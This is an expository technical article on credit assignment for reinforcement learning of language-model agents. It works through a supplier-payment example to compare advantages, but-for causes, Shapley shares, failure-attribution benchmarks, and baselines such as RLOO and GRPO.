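# Credit Assignment in Long Agent Episodes Judged After the Fact

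## Agent episodes, late verdicts and the problem of credit

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly writing text, often with a call to a tool such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and reading what comes back. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives a number as a reward for each attempt, and shifts towards the behaviour that earned more. For many tasks the only reward comes at the end, when a test suite passes or an auditor finds a mistake in the accounts. By then the agent may have made a hundred choices, and one judgement covers them all. Credit assignment is the problem of working out from that judgement which choices helped and which did harm.

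### Episodes and their length

An *episode* is one complete attempt at a task, from the first instruction to the agent's last action. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of work on long tasks, defines a *session* as a continuous period of interaction between a user and an agent. An episode can span several sessions or share one with other episodes. A *step* is the text the agent writes in one turn, including any tool call, up to the next observation. A single step can contain thousands of *tokens*, the words or fragments of words in which models write. The *verdict* is the judgement of the whole episode by an outside test, person or audit, and it serves as the episode's reward.

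*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models and lists typical episode lengths for the environments in which researchers train and test agents.

| Environment | The agent's work | Steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, WebShop | Household chores in a text simulation; purchases in a simulated shop | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| WebArena | Errands on simulated websites | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
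| SWE-bench | Repairs to real software projects | 20 to over 100 | 100,000 to over 500,000 |
| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

The ranges are rough. In one SWE-bench set-up that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 steps and 131,000 tokens, while answering a school mathematics problem takes one step and a few hundred tokens. Length also depends on the *harness*, the software around the model that runs its tools and stores its notes. Chen and colleagues argue that the harness often limits an agent more than the model does. Some failures therefore don't result from any choice the model made.

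### Minsky's question

The problem is much older than language models. Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, considered programs that play chess or checkers. Success is clearly defined for such a program, since it wins or loses, but each result depends on a vast number of internal decisions, and Minsky asked how to divide the credit among them. He imagined a task with a million decisions and considered giving each one a millionth of the credit. He thought this works only where the decisions contribute more or less independently, and that machines built that way are weak at solving problems. He preferred Allen Newell's remedy, which was to break the task into subgoals and reward each one that the program reaches. Newell doubted that a win, loss or draw alone carried enough information for a machine to learn anything in the time available.

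Both halves of that discussion are still current. The simplest training methods for language models give every step of an episode the same credit. Chen and colleagues found across 1,547 papers that researchers respond to longer tasks much as Newell did, by creating signals for individual steps.

Sutton's doctoral thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984), addressed the temporal part of the problem. His learning system had to control a moving cart, and its only feedback was a failure signal, for instance when the cart ran into the end of its track. One component chose the actions, and another learned from the failures to evaluate the situation at each moment, which gave the first component feedback before the next failure. The other part of the problem is structural credit assignment, which Tavakoli, in *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement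 learning*, describes as dividing the credit for an action among the learner's internal components. In a neural network, backpropagation does this by computing how each weight affected the action's probability, but it doesn't help determine whether step 3 or step 40 ruined the episode.

### What "late" can mean

An agent that repairs a program may take eighty steps in twenty minutes and get its test results a second later. This verdict is late only in that many choices separate it from an early mistake. An agent that files a tax return may take only six steps but wait a year for the tax office to object. The tax office never examines most returns, so most of these episodes receive no verdict at all.

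These three conditions can occur together, but they cause different problems. A longer episode has more steps that could be responsible for a failure, and Chen and colleagues conclude that a single result becomes less informative as the task gets longer. It is hard to say in general how much less. Zhang at one point estimates that the signal for each action is roughly a hundred times worse in a hundred-step episode than in a single-step one, but later in the same survey rejects any multiplier that depends on length alone, because the noise also depends on how the actions vary together and on what the trainer subtracts from the reward. The later statement is more reliable, since a mistake is easier to find among fifty steps of routine formatting than among fifty real decisions.

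The learning formulas below count time in steps, not days. A long wait for a verdict can still do harm, because developers may have replaced the model by the time it arrives. Missing verdicts change which episodes the trainer can learn from, and treating them as successes introduces wrong labels.

### Policy, value and advantage

The *state* $s_t$ is the situation just before step $t$: the instruction, everything the agent has read and written so far, and the condition of the files, accounts or web pages it is working on. The agent usually sees only part of the state. For example, it sees only the results of its queries to a database, not the rest of the data. The *policy* $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. An action is everything the agent writes in one step, so its probability is the product of the probabilities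 of its tokens.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the episode. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definition, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

$$Z_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k$$

If the verdict $R$ is the only reward and $\gamma = 1$, the return from every step of the episode is $R$, so it cannot be used to distinguish step 3 from step 90.

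Averages can. The *value* of a state is the average verdict to expect from there if the current policy carries on. The action value is the same average once the agent has taken a particular action, and the *advantage* is the difference between the two:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s], \qquad Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s,a], \qquad A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Because $V(s)$ is the average of $Q(s,a)$ over the actions the policy might choose, the advantages in any state average to zero. An advantage therefore compares an action with the policy's average performance in that state, so a mediocre action has a positive advantage if the policy does worse on average.

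### The policy-gradient rule

Training aims to raise the average verdict, $J(\theta)$. Write $\tau$ for an episode and $P_\theta(\tau)$ for its probability under the policy. Then

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau), \qquad \nabla_\theta J = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau),$$

where the second formula uses the identity $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$. The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because they do not depend on $\theta$. What remains is

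$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; R(\tau)\Big].$$

This is REINFORCE, which Zhang describes as the simplest policy-gradient method. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction to move the weights to make action $a_t$ more likely, and the verdict sets how far to move, with the same verdict applied to every step.

Two replacements bring in the advantage without changing the average. Given the state and the action, the verdict averages out to $Q(s_t,a_t)$, so $Q$ can stand in its place. And for any state $\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$, so subtracting $V(s_t)$, which does not depend on the action, adds nothing on average. Hence

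$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; A(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

In practice a trainer samples some episodes and changes the weights by $\alpha \sum_t c_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, where $\alpha$ is a small step size and $c_t$ is the credit for step $t$. Positive credit makes the action more likely and negative credit makes it less likely, in proportion to the size of the credit. Methods that divide a verdict among the steps differ mainly in how they choose $c_t$. The true advantage would be a good choice, but a trainer can't compute it from a single episode.

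### The payment example

The true advantages are easy to work out by hand in a small enough case. Suppose a company tells an agent to pay a supplier, and the agent does so in four steps.

1. It opens a ledger to find the supplier's bank details. With probability 80% it picks the current ledger, and with probability 20% an outdated one.
2. It formats the payment order.
3. It runs a check with probability 50%, whichever ledger it opened, and otherwise skips it. The check repairs any wrong details.
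4. It submits the order.

The verdict is 1 if the supplier gets the money and 0 if not. The agent fails only in the 10% of episodes where it opens the outdated ledger and then skips the check. The transcript records which file the agent opened, so the two ledgers lead to different states, even if nothing has warned the agent that one is outdated.

After the current ledger the payment always succeeds, so the value there is 1. After the outdated ledger everything hangs on the check, and the value is 0.5. The value at the start is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$. If the agent has opened the outdated ledger and then skips the check, the value falls to 0. Formatting and submitting change nothing. The advantage of each step is the value after it minus the value before it:

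| Episode | Probability | Verdict | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current ledger, check run or skipped | 80% | 1 | +0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Outdated ledger, check run | 10% | 1 | −0.4 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Outdated ledger, check skipped | 10% | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.9 |

In the failed episode the advantages sum to −0.9, which is the verdict minus the starting value. The intermediate values cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, used the same identity for predictions in general, where the final outcome minus an early prediction equals the sum of the changes in prediction between them.

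Advantages, though, add up to the verdict minus the starting value only if the environment adds no randomness. If the bank's server lost one order in twenty after submission, a correct payment could still fail, and none of the agent's steps would have caused the resulting drop in value. The sum of the advantages would then leave out the change in value due to chance.

In the second row, the payment succeeded because a check caught the agent's choice of an outdated ledger. A verdict on the whole episode doesn't reveal that mistake, and a trainer who credits every step with the success rewards the choice of ledger along with the check.

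### Two questions under one word

Pignatelli and colleagues list six later paraphrases of Minsky's question, which agree informally, but conclude that it is still unclear what credit is mathematically. Zhang also warns against combining predictive value, plausibility and causal contribution into one unspecified number. Much of the confusion comes from using the word "credit" for two different questions. A trainer wants to know which change to the weights will improve the policy on average, while someone investigating a failed payment wants to know which step caused that particular failure.

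A credit assignment method can train the policy correctly without showing an investigator which step caused a failure. REINFORCE with the raw verdict as credit is one example. In the failed payment the verdict is 0, so every step gets zero credit, which doesn't identify the faulty step, and the episode changes no weights. The policy still learns to check after opening an outdated ledger, because episodes that run the check there earn 1 and make checking more likely, while those that skip it earn 0 and have no effect. If one adjustable number, the log-odds of running the check, governs the choice at step 3, its average gradient per visit to that state is 0.25, the same as with the true advantages as credit.

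True advantages are more informative, but they do not measure blame either. Suppose the agent ran the check 90% of the time instead of 50%. The value after the outdated ledger would rise to 0.9 and the starting value to 0.98. A failed episode with the same four actions would then have advantages of −0.08, 0, −0.9 and 0. Most of the penalty would now fall on step 3, because the policy had become good at recovering from step 1. That is right for training, but it is an odd account of what went wrong with this payment, since the ledger was just as wrong and the missing check just as necessary as before.

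What the agent could have known also complicates credit assignment. Zhang separates decision errors, where the agent had enough information and chose badly, from information gaps, where no available action could have supplied what it needed to know, and notes that most current methods ignore the difference. If both ledgers carried the same name and date, and the agent had no way to tell them apart, opening the wrong one was bad luck, but that step's advantage is still −0.4. One investigator might therefore excuse step 1 and fault only the skipped check. Another might reply that doing either step differently would have got the supplier paid. The answer depends on which of several definitions of responsibility is used.

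## What it means for a step to be responsible

In the failed payment, the agent opened an outdated ledger, formatted the order, skipped the check and submitted. Researchers define responsibility in at least five ways, and the definitions lead to different conclusions about this episode even though every probability in it is known.

### Four definitions that need no averaging over orders

Skipping the check had a slightly worse *advantage* (−0.5) than opening the wrong ledger (−0.4). Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to coding agents in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They restart the agent many times from points along a failed episode, estimate the chance of success at each point, and call the step with the largest drop decisive. The decisive step in the payment example is step 3, which accounts for 56% of the loss, compared with 44% for step 1.

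A *but-for cause* is a step where a different action would have made the episode succeed, even if the agent's other actions had stayed the same. The supplier would have been paid if the agent had opened the current ledger and still skipped the check, or if it had opened the outdated ledger and run the check. Steps 1 and 3 are therefore both but-for causes. Different formatting would have changed nothing, and withholding the order would still have left the supplier unpaid. This test doesn't divide the blame between steps 1 and 3, because each counts as a full cause of the same failure.

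The *earliest saving correction* is the first step that passes the but-for test, here step 1. Benchmarks for locating failures often use some version of this definition and call the result the decisive error or root cause. The versions differ in what happens after the correction. *ReCast* (2026) re-executes the episode from the corrected step, and *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) also takes the earliest correction that leads to success. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) instead assumes that the rest of the episode unfolds correctly. Read literally, that would make the harmless formatting step decisive too if it came first, because if everything after the redone formatting went right, the check would repair the bank details. This definition therefore works only once somebody has decided which steps contain errors.

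The *point of no return* is the first step after which success stays out of reach. In the payment example this is step 3, because the agent could still have recovered until it skipped the check. Real success rates are estimates, so Shen and colleagues require the upper confidence bound on success to be at most 15% at that step and at every later one. This definition is the most useful one for deciding when to abandon an attempt and restart. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, distinguishes the decisive error, the loss of recoverability and the first visible sign of trouble. In the payment example, the decisive error would be step 1, the loss of recoverability would be step 3, and the first visible sign would be the verdict, because nothing in the transcript looks wrong before then.

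### Shapley shares

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players. To apply it to an episode, choose a *reference action* for every step, meaning what the agent would have done instead. Let $W(S)$ be the average verdict when the steps in a set $S$ keep their actual actions and all the others take their reference actions. With $n$ steps, the share of step $i$ is

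$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[W(S \cup \{i\}) - W(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all steps. In words, start with every step at its reference action, switch the steps to their actual actions one at a time, and note how much the average verdict changes with each switch. Do this in every possible order and average the changes. The shares always add up to the verdict with all the actual actions minus the average verdict with all the reference actions.

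Formatting and submitting never change $W$, so only the relative order of steps 1 and 3 matters. Suppose the reference is the correct action, which is opening the current ledger at step 1 and running the check at step 3. The payment then succeeds unless both steps go wrong, so $W$ is 1 with no actual actions, with step 1 alone or with step 3 alone, and 0 with both. If the reference is the policy's usual behaviour, these four values are 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0. The 0.8 is the chance that the agent opens the current ledger, which it must do for the payment to succeed when the check is skipped.

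| Reference | Order of switching | Step 1 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct action | 1, then 3 | 0 | −1 |
| | 3, then 1 | −1 | 0 |
| | **Average** | **−0.5** | **−0.5** |
| Usual behaviour | 1, then 3 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| | 3, then 1 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| | **Average** | **−0.6** | **−0.3** |

With the correct action as reference, the two steps split the blame 0.5/0.5. With the usual behaviour as reference, step 1 gets twice as much as step 3, although its advantage is smaller in magnitude. As the table shows, the advantages −0.4 and −0.5 are the changes in the order the steps happened, and Shapley averages these with the changes in the reverse order. When two errors are harmful only together, the one the policy makes less often gets the larger share. This agent opens the outdated ledger 20% of the time and skips the check 50% of the time. If it skipped the check only 10% of the time, the shares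 would be −0.44 for step 1 and −0.54 for step 3, so step 3 would get the larger share.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) shows the same dependence on the reference behaviour in a small grid world where an agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. When the reference is random behaviour, all 13 steps of a perfect run receive roughly equal credit, though it tapers off after the door. When the reference is a navigator that heads for the goal but ignores walls, the steps after the door receive almost nothing, because the navigator would have taken them anyway. Neither result is wrong, but a Shapley share is not much use unless the reader knows which reference was used.

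Shares of this kind also can't simply replace advantages in training. Li and colleagues state that the shares give the same average policy gradient as the raw verdict, but in the payment example they don't if each step's share is used as the credit for that step alone. After the outdated ledger, step 3 has a share of +0.3 when the agent runs the check and −0.3 when it doesn't, which gives an average gradient of 0.15 per visit instead of the correct 0.25. The rest of the check's effect goes to step 1, whose share rises from −0.6 to −0.2 when the agent runs the check. The update still makes checking more likely, but by less than it should.

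Computing exact Shapley shares requires evaluating every subset of the actions. In *CASI*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide the value of an advertising search among five queries that a model writes together, which takes 31 evaluations. A hundred steps would take about $10^{30}$. Two substitutes need far fewer evaluations. One removes each action in turn from the full set, which resembles the but-for test, and the other tries each action alone. If the actions' effects add up, either method gives the exact Shapley shares. Otherwise, Cheng and colleagues prove that even both sets of measurements together don't determine the shares once there are four or more actions. Their proof changes the value of a subset that neither method measures, such as two queries out of four, which changes the shares but none of the measurements.

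An average over hypothetical cases can also mislead someone investigating a single incident. The −0.1 for step 3 in the table comes mostly from imagined episodes with the current ledger, where skipping the check did no harm. *FunnelAudit* (2026), a study of recommender systems, raises the same problem with Shapley-type scores in general, because they measure average contribution and some of their comparisons start from cases in which the incident never happened. The scores still correlated strongly with incident responsibility in that study, at 0.85 to 0.97.

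### Rerunning a step reruns everything after it

All of these definitions depend on what would have happened if the step had been different. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) tests this by experiment. The tool keeps the steps before step $k$ as they were, resamples step $k$ from the same model, and runs the episode to its end many times. The change in the failure rate is the effect of step $k$.

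A rerun from one step also makes the model redo every later choice, so a harmless step can look responsible for the failure. In the failed payment, reruns succeed 90% of the time from step 1, 50% from step 2, 50% from step 3, and never from step 4. Formatting the order at step 2 seems to matter as much as skipping the check at step 3, but only because a rerun from step 2 gives the agent another chance to run the check. In a longer episode, every harmless step before the check would show at least the same effect.

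Shah therefore looks for the *point of commitment*, the latest step from which a rerun still makes a statistically clear difference. In the payment example, this is step 3. This criterion excludes the formatting step, but it also excludes opening the ledger, which was just as necessary for the failure. Using advantages instead excludes only the formatting step and keeps both errors.

Neither approach divides blame evenly when a failure needs two errors. If an investigator keeps one error in place and corrects the other, whichever error is corrected looks fully responsible, so the two effects add up to about 2. If the other step is free to go right, as it usually would, each error looks almost harmless. Shapley averaging includes both situations. Shah tested it on an artificial three-step model that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong, and got shares of 0.44 and 0.45 for those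 steps and about 0 for the third. The shares added up to 0.909, against a correct total of 0.91. This is good evidence that the program computes what it should, but weaker evidence about real agents, because the test had a known causal structure and the demonstrations used mock tools that the program could safely run again.

### When a step's effect can be known at all

Zhang gives conditions under which reruns measure a definite effect. Let $a$ be the action the agent took and $a'$ a replacement drawn from a stated reference. The quantity of interest is the average of $R(a) - R(a')$, the difference between the two verdicts. The average difference over paired reruns is an unbiased estimate of it under four premises:

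1. The states and actions in the comparison come from the distribution that the investigator has declared.
2. Before each run, the investigator restores everything that can affect the result. This includes files, accounts and hidden settings as well as the transcript.
3. Both actions are possible in that state, and each means the same thing whenever the agent takes it.
4. Both runs continue under the same policy, for the same length, with the same judge and the same treatment of chance.

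Suppose an investigator restores the state after the outdated ledger and estimates the effect of skipping the check. The effect is −1 compared with running the check, and −0.5 compared with the policy's usual mixture of skipping and running it. Both estimates are correct, but they use different baselines.

The result concerns an average, so it doesn't establish what would have happened to one particular payment with the same luck. Li and colleagues try to answer that question by reusing the observed chance events as long as the imagined episode matches the real one and drawing new ones where it departs. This is a modelling convention that no data can confirm. It may also preserve little of the original luck for language models, because their state includes all the text so far and a single different sentence counts as a departure.

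Without restored states, judging an action is much harder. Zhang's second result is that the text log may not show even whether the action helped or harmed. For example, suppose an agent can send payments by route 1 or route 0, and the bank has a hidden setting $Z$ that is equally likely to be 1 or 0. The agent reacts to something the log doesn't record and always picks the route that matches $Z$. Every payment succeeds. The log therefore contains identical histories, an even split between the two routes, and only successes.

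Zhang leaves the unobserved outcomes unstated, but they are easy to fill in. The brackets mark outcomes that never occur in the log.

| | Route 1 when $Z=1$ | Route 0 when $Z=1$ | Route 1 when $Z=0$ | Route 0 when $Z=0$ | Average effect of route 1 over route 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 1 | (0) | (1) | 1 | +½ |
| World B | 1 | (1) | (0) | 1 | −½ |

In world A, route 1 always works and route 0 fails when $Z=1$. Choosing route 1 gains a point half the time and makes no difference otherwise, so its average effect is $\tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = +\tfrac12$. In world B, route 0 always works and route 1 fails when $Z=0$, so the average effect is $\tfrac12(1-1) + \tfrac12(0-1) = -\tfrac12$. Both worlds produce the same log, so collecting more episodes or using a better model to read them wouldn't help. A few reruns with the hidden setting restored and the other route forced would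 distinguish the worlds.

Logs can support causal claims under stronger assumptions. Within each group of matching states, the choice of action must be unrelated to how well either action would have worked, and the agent must sometimes take each action. The two-route agent violates the first condition because it chooses its route based on the setting that determines success. Zhang therefore treats the scores of critics and step judges as predictions until someone has checked them against reruns.

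### Omissions, bad luck and searches

Step 3 of the payment example treats skipping the check as an action. A real transcript would more likely show the agent formatting the order and then submitting it, with no entry for the missing check. The −0.5 would then fall on the submission, when the agent could have checked but didn't. Some benchmarks have rules that exclude this kind of blame. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a later failure to notice an error never replaces the step that introduced it, so the ledger would be the only root cause.

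Omissions cause a different problem for the but-for test because there are too many of them. The agent also failed to telephone the supplier or ask its manager, and doing either might have saved the payment. Advantages avoid this problem but can give no weight to omissions that matter. If the policy never telephones suppliers, not telephoning is its usual behaviour and so has an advantage of zero, however sensible a call would have been.

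The definitions also disagree when bad luck causes the failure. If the bank's server loses an order that the agent prepared perfectly, no step has a negative advantage, which seems right. The point of no return is the submission, because success becomes impossible once the order is lost. Rerunning the episode from any step up to the submission would usually succeed, so an investigator who lets chance vary between runs could find a "saving correction" at the first step. Li and colleagues test a similar case, in which a coin toss decides the reward regardless of the agent's last action. Of the methods they compare, only the advantage and their own Shapley value give that action zero credit.

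Any definition that keeps later actions fixed misses the effect of steps that gather information. Suppose the agent could have opened an index showing which ledger was current, and would have followed it. If we add that step but keep the agent's other actions the same, it still opens the outdated ledger, so not opening the index isn't a but-for cause of the failure. If the agent chooses again after reading the index, the payment succeeds. Reading the index matters only through the decisions it changes, so its advantage depends on the policy, and an agent that reads the index but ignores it gains nothing.

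A search that finds nothing can still have been sensible to try. *SearchAuditor* (2026), which examines agents that do long web searches, lets its annotators select an exploratory query only if it set the harmful direction that the agent later followed, not merely because it was unhelpful.

### Why annotators choose different steps

People often disagree about which steps are responsible for a failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which three experts independently read 289 records of several agents working together. Each expert could mark any number of steps as having caused the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. Disagreement between pairs of experts reached about 60%.

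A failure can have several valid explanations, depending on how the reader thinks the task should have gone, according to In and colleagues. In one of their examples, an analyst who expects the agents to start by searching the web blames a step that another analyst, who accepts writing code first, considers fine. This is plausible, but the percentages alone don't establish it. Experts who share a view of the task will still disagree if one marks more steps than the other, and some of the marks are presumably mistakes. The experts also received no instruction to prefer one perspective. Three careful people could disagree about the payment for that reason alone. One using the but-for test would mark steps 1 and 3, one looking for the earliest saving correction would mark step 1, and one looking for the point of no return would mark step 3.

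Labelers who follow the same rule can still disagree about which step is responsible. Shen and colleagues had a human engineer and an AI model identify the earliest mistake in the same 30 failed coding episodes, using the same written instructions. The two gave the same answer in 15 episodes.

A definition can pick out a single responsible step. *ReCast* correctly calls its root cause "unique by definition", but it is unique only because the definition takes the earliest candidate. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) is more explicit that the choice is a convention. When several repairs would each save the episode, it uses preset principles of responsibility to choose between them. The rule must also specify what replaces the original action and whether later steps stay the same, or two annotators can follow it faithfully and reach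 different answers.

Even a complete rule may not identify any step as responsible. Suppose the agent opened the outdated ledger and also entered the wrong amount, with no check available. The payment would still fail if only one error were corrected, so neither is a but-for cause. With the correct actions as reference, Shapley gives each error half the blame. If a benchmark requires exactly one label for this payment, the choice between the two errors is arbitrary, and an attribution method that picks the other one is marked wrong.

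## Baselines and group-relative advantages

A trainer can improve an agent without choosing between these definitions of responsibility, because the updates only have to help on average. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, does this by crediting every step with the raw verdict. Its successors RLOO and GRPO also give every step in an episode the same credit, but they first compare the verdict with an expected result.

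### What a baseline changes

That expected result is the *baseline*, $b$, and the credit for each step becomes $R - b$. Subtracting the value $V(s)$ leaves the average gradient unchanged because the gradients of the log-probabilities average to zero in every state. The same argument applies to any number that is independent of the action once the state is known.

The baseline can depend on the task, the state or the results of other episodes without changing the average gradient, as long as it does not depend on the action. Subtracting the episode's own verdict, for instance, which depends on the action, would make the credit zero every time, so the policy would learn nothing.

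What the baseline does change is the noise. Write $g$ for the gradient of the log-probability with respect to a single weight. The update to that weight is $(R-b)\,g$, and since its mean $\mu$ doesn't depend on $b$, its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var} = \mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)^2 g^2\big] - \mu^2, \qquad \text{smallest at} \quad b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R\,g^2]}{\mathbb{E}[g^2]}.$$

If $g^2$ is the same for every action, the best constant is simply the average verdict.

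Suppose one weight sets the log-odds of running the check in the payment example, regardless of which ledger the agent opened. Then $g$ is +0.5 when the agent runs the check and −0.5 when it skips it, and the true gradient is 0.05. The last column below shows how many episodes a trainer must average before the standard error falls to 0.05, equal to the true gradient.

| Baseline | Credit for success | Credit for failure | Variance of the update | Episodes |
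|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | 0 | 0.2225 | 89 |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.06 | 24 |
| 0.9, the average verdict | +0.1 | −0.9 | 0.02 | 8 |
| Value of the state before step 3 | 0 or +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.01 | 4 |

Without a baseline, most of the noise comes from the 80% of episodes with the current ledger, where the payment succeeds whether or not the agent checks, and the update strongly reinforces whichever choice it made. Subtracting 0.9 makes these updates ten times smaller. The baseline in the last row removes them, but it requires an estimate of the value of each state, which usually means training a critic.

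The other three rows do not change how credit is assigned within the episode. With one final verdict and a constant baseline, steps 1 to 4 all receive $R - b$. The baseline makes a failure count for more than a success, but formatting the order gets the same credit as opening the ledger.

### Using other attempts as the baseline

A trainer doesn't know that the average verdict is 0.9, and it varies from task to task. Kool, van Hoof and Welling proposed a remedy in 2019 that needs no extra model. The agent attempts the same task $G$ times, and the average verdict of the other attempts serves as the baseline for each one:

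$$c_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j.$$

This is REINFORCE leave-one-out, or RLOO. *Back to Basics* (2024), which applies it to language models, compares the other attempts to a parameter-free value function that the trainer re-estimates at each update. Leaving out attempt $i$ keeps the baseline independent of the actions being evaluated and the gradient exactly unbiased, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) gives the objective for agents that take many steps. It sums over all the steps but still uses only one advantage per episode.

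Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the average of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma}, \qquad \bar R = \frac1G\sum_{j=1}^G R_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^G (R_j - \bar R)^2}.$$

Including an attempt in its own baseline looks as if it should bias the gradient, because the baseline then depends on that attempt's actions. It turns out to be harmless, because the effect is the same for every attempt:

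$$R_i - \bar R = \frac{G-1}{G}\; c_i^{\text{RLOO}}.$$

With ten attempts, every update points in the same direction but is nine tenths as large, which a slightly larger step size would offset. Dividing by $\sigma$ is a bigger change.

GRPO then applies $\hat A_i$ to every token that the model wrote in attempt $i$, and leaves out the text that came back from tools. If attempt $i$ contains $L_i$ such tokens, the trainer maximises

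$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^G \frac1{L_i}\sum_{k=1}^{L_i} \min\!\Big(\rho_{i,k}\hat A_i,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,k},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\Big),$$

where $\rho_{i,k}$ is the probability of token $k$ under the current weights divided by its probability when the agent made the attempt. On the first update $\rho$ is 1 and the formula gives the usual policy gradient. If the trainer reuses the attempts for further updates, the clip removes the incentive to push a token's probability more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ further in the direction of its credit. The clip comes from proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method that normally uses a critic. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, GRPO and RLOO differ in practice mainly in this clipping and in how they penalise the model for drifting from its starting point.

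GRPO remains a standard baseline for research on agents. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) builds a finer method on top of it for long web searches. The paper also describes how GRPO gives every turn the same advantage, so one verdict has to supervise more turns as episodes get longer.

### Ten payments and one failure

Suppose the agent attempts the payment ten times and fails once, which is the most likely result at a 90% success rate. The group average is 0.9 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.3$. The credits in the failed episode compare with the true advantages as follows.

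| | Step 1: outdated ledger | Step 2: format | Step 3: skip check | Step 4: submit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True advantage | −0.4 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Verdict minus group average | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| After dividing by 0.3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

The formatting and submission steps get the full penalty. On average, one of the nine successful attempts also opens the outdated ledger, but the check catches the mistake. In that attempt, choosing the outdated ledger earns +0.1 (+0.33 after scaling) instead of −0.4.

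Over many episodes these errors cancel. When the agent skips the check, payments succeed 80% of the time, so with a baseline of 0.9 the average credit for skipping is $0.8 - 0.9 = -0.1$. When it runs the check, payments always succeed, so the average credit for running it is $+0.1$. The average is $-0.4$ for opening the outdated ledger, $+0.1$ for opening the current one, and zero for formatting. Each average equals the action's true advantage, averaged over the states in which the agent takes it.

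Even within one state, the comparison between actions is correct. After the outdated ledger, running the check gets an advantage of +0.1 and skipping it gets −0.9, while the true advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. Both are 0.4 too low, but the gap between the two actions is still 1, and the average gradient depends only on that gap. The error only adds noise, because it makes the reward for running the check too small and the penalty for skipping it too large, and these two effects cancel on average.

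### Dividing by the standard deviation, and by the length

The effect of scaling is easier to see from the update that a whole group produces. Let $\bar g_+$ be the average gradient of the log-probabilities over the successful attempts and $\bar g_-$ the average over the failed ones. For pass-or-fail verdicts,

$$\frac1G\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)\,g_i = \sigma^2\,(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-).$$

The group's policy update is the average log-probability gradient of its successful episodes minus that of its failed ones, multiplied by $\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Dividing the advantages by $\sigma$ reduces this factor to $\sigma$.

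| Successes in ten | Credit for success / failure | After scaling | Weight of the group | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 / – | 0 / – | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | +0.1 / −0.9 | +0.33 / −3 | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| 5 | +0.5 / −0.5 | +1 / −1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | +0.9 / −0.1 | +3 / −0.33 | 0.09 | 0.3 |

Scaling raises the weight of a group with one failure from 36% to 60% of an evenly split group's weight. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this a difficulty bias because it gives tasks that are very easy or very hard for the model more weight than their contribution to the average verdict justifies.

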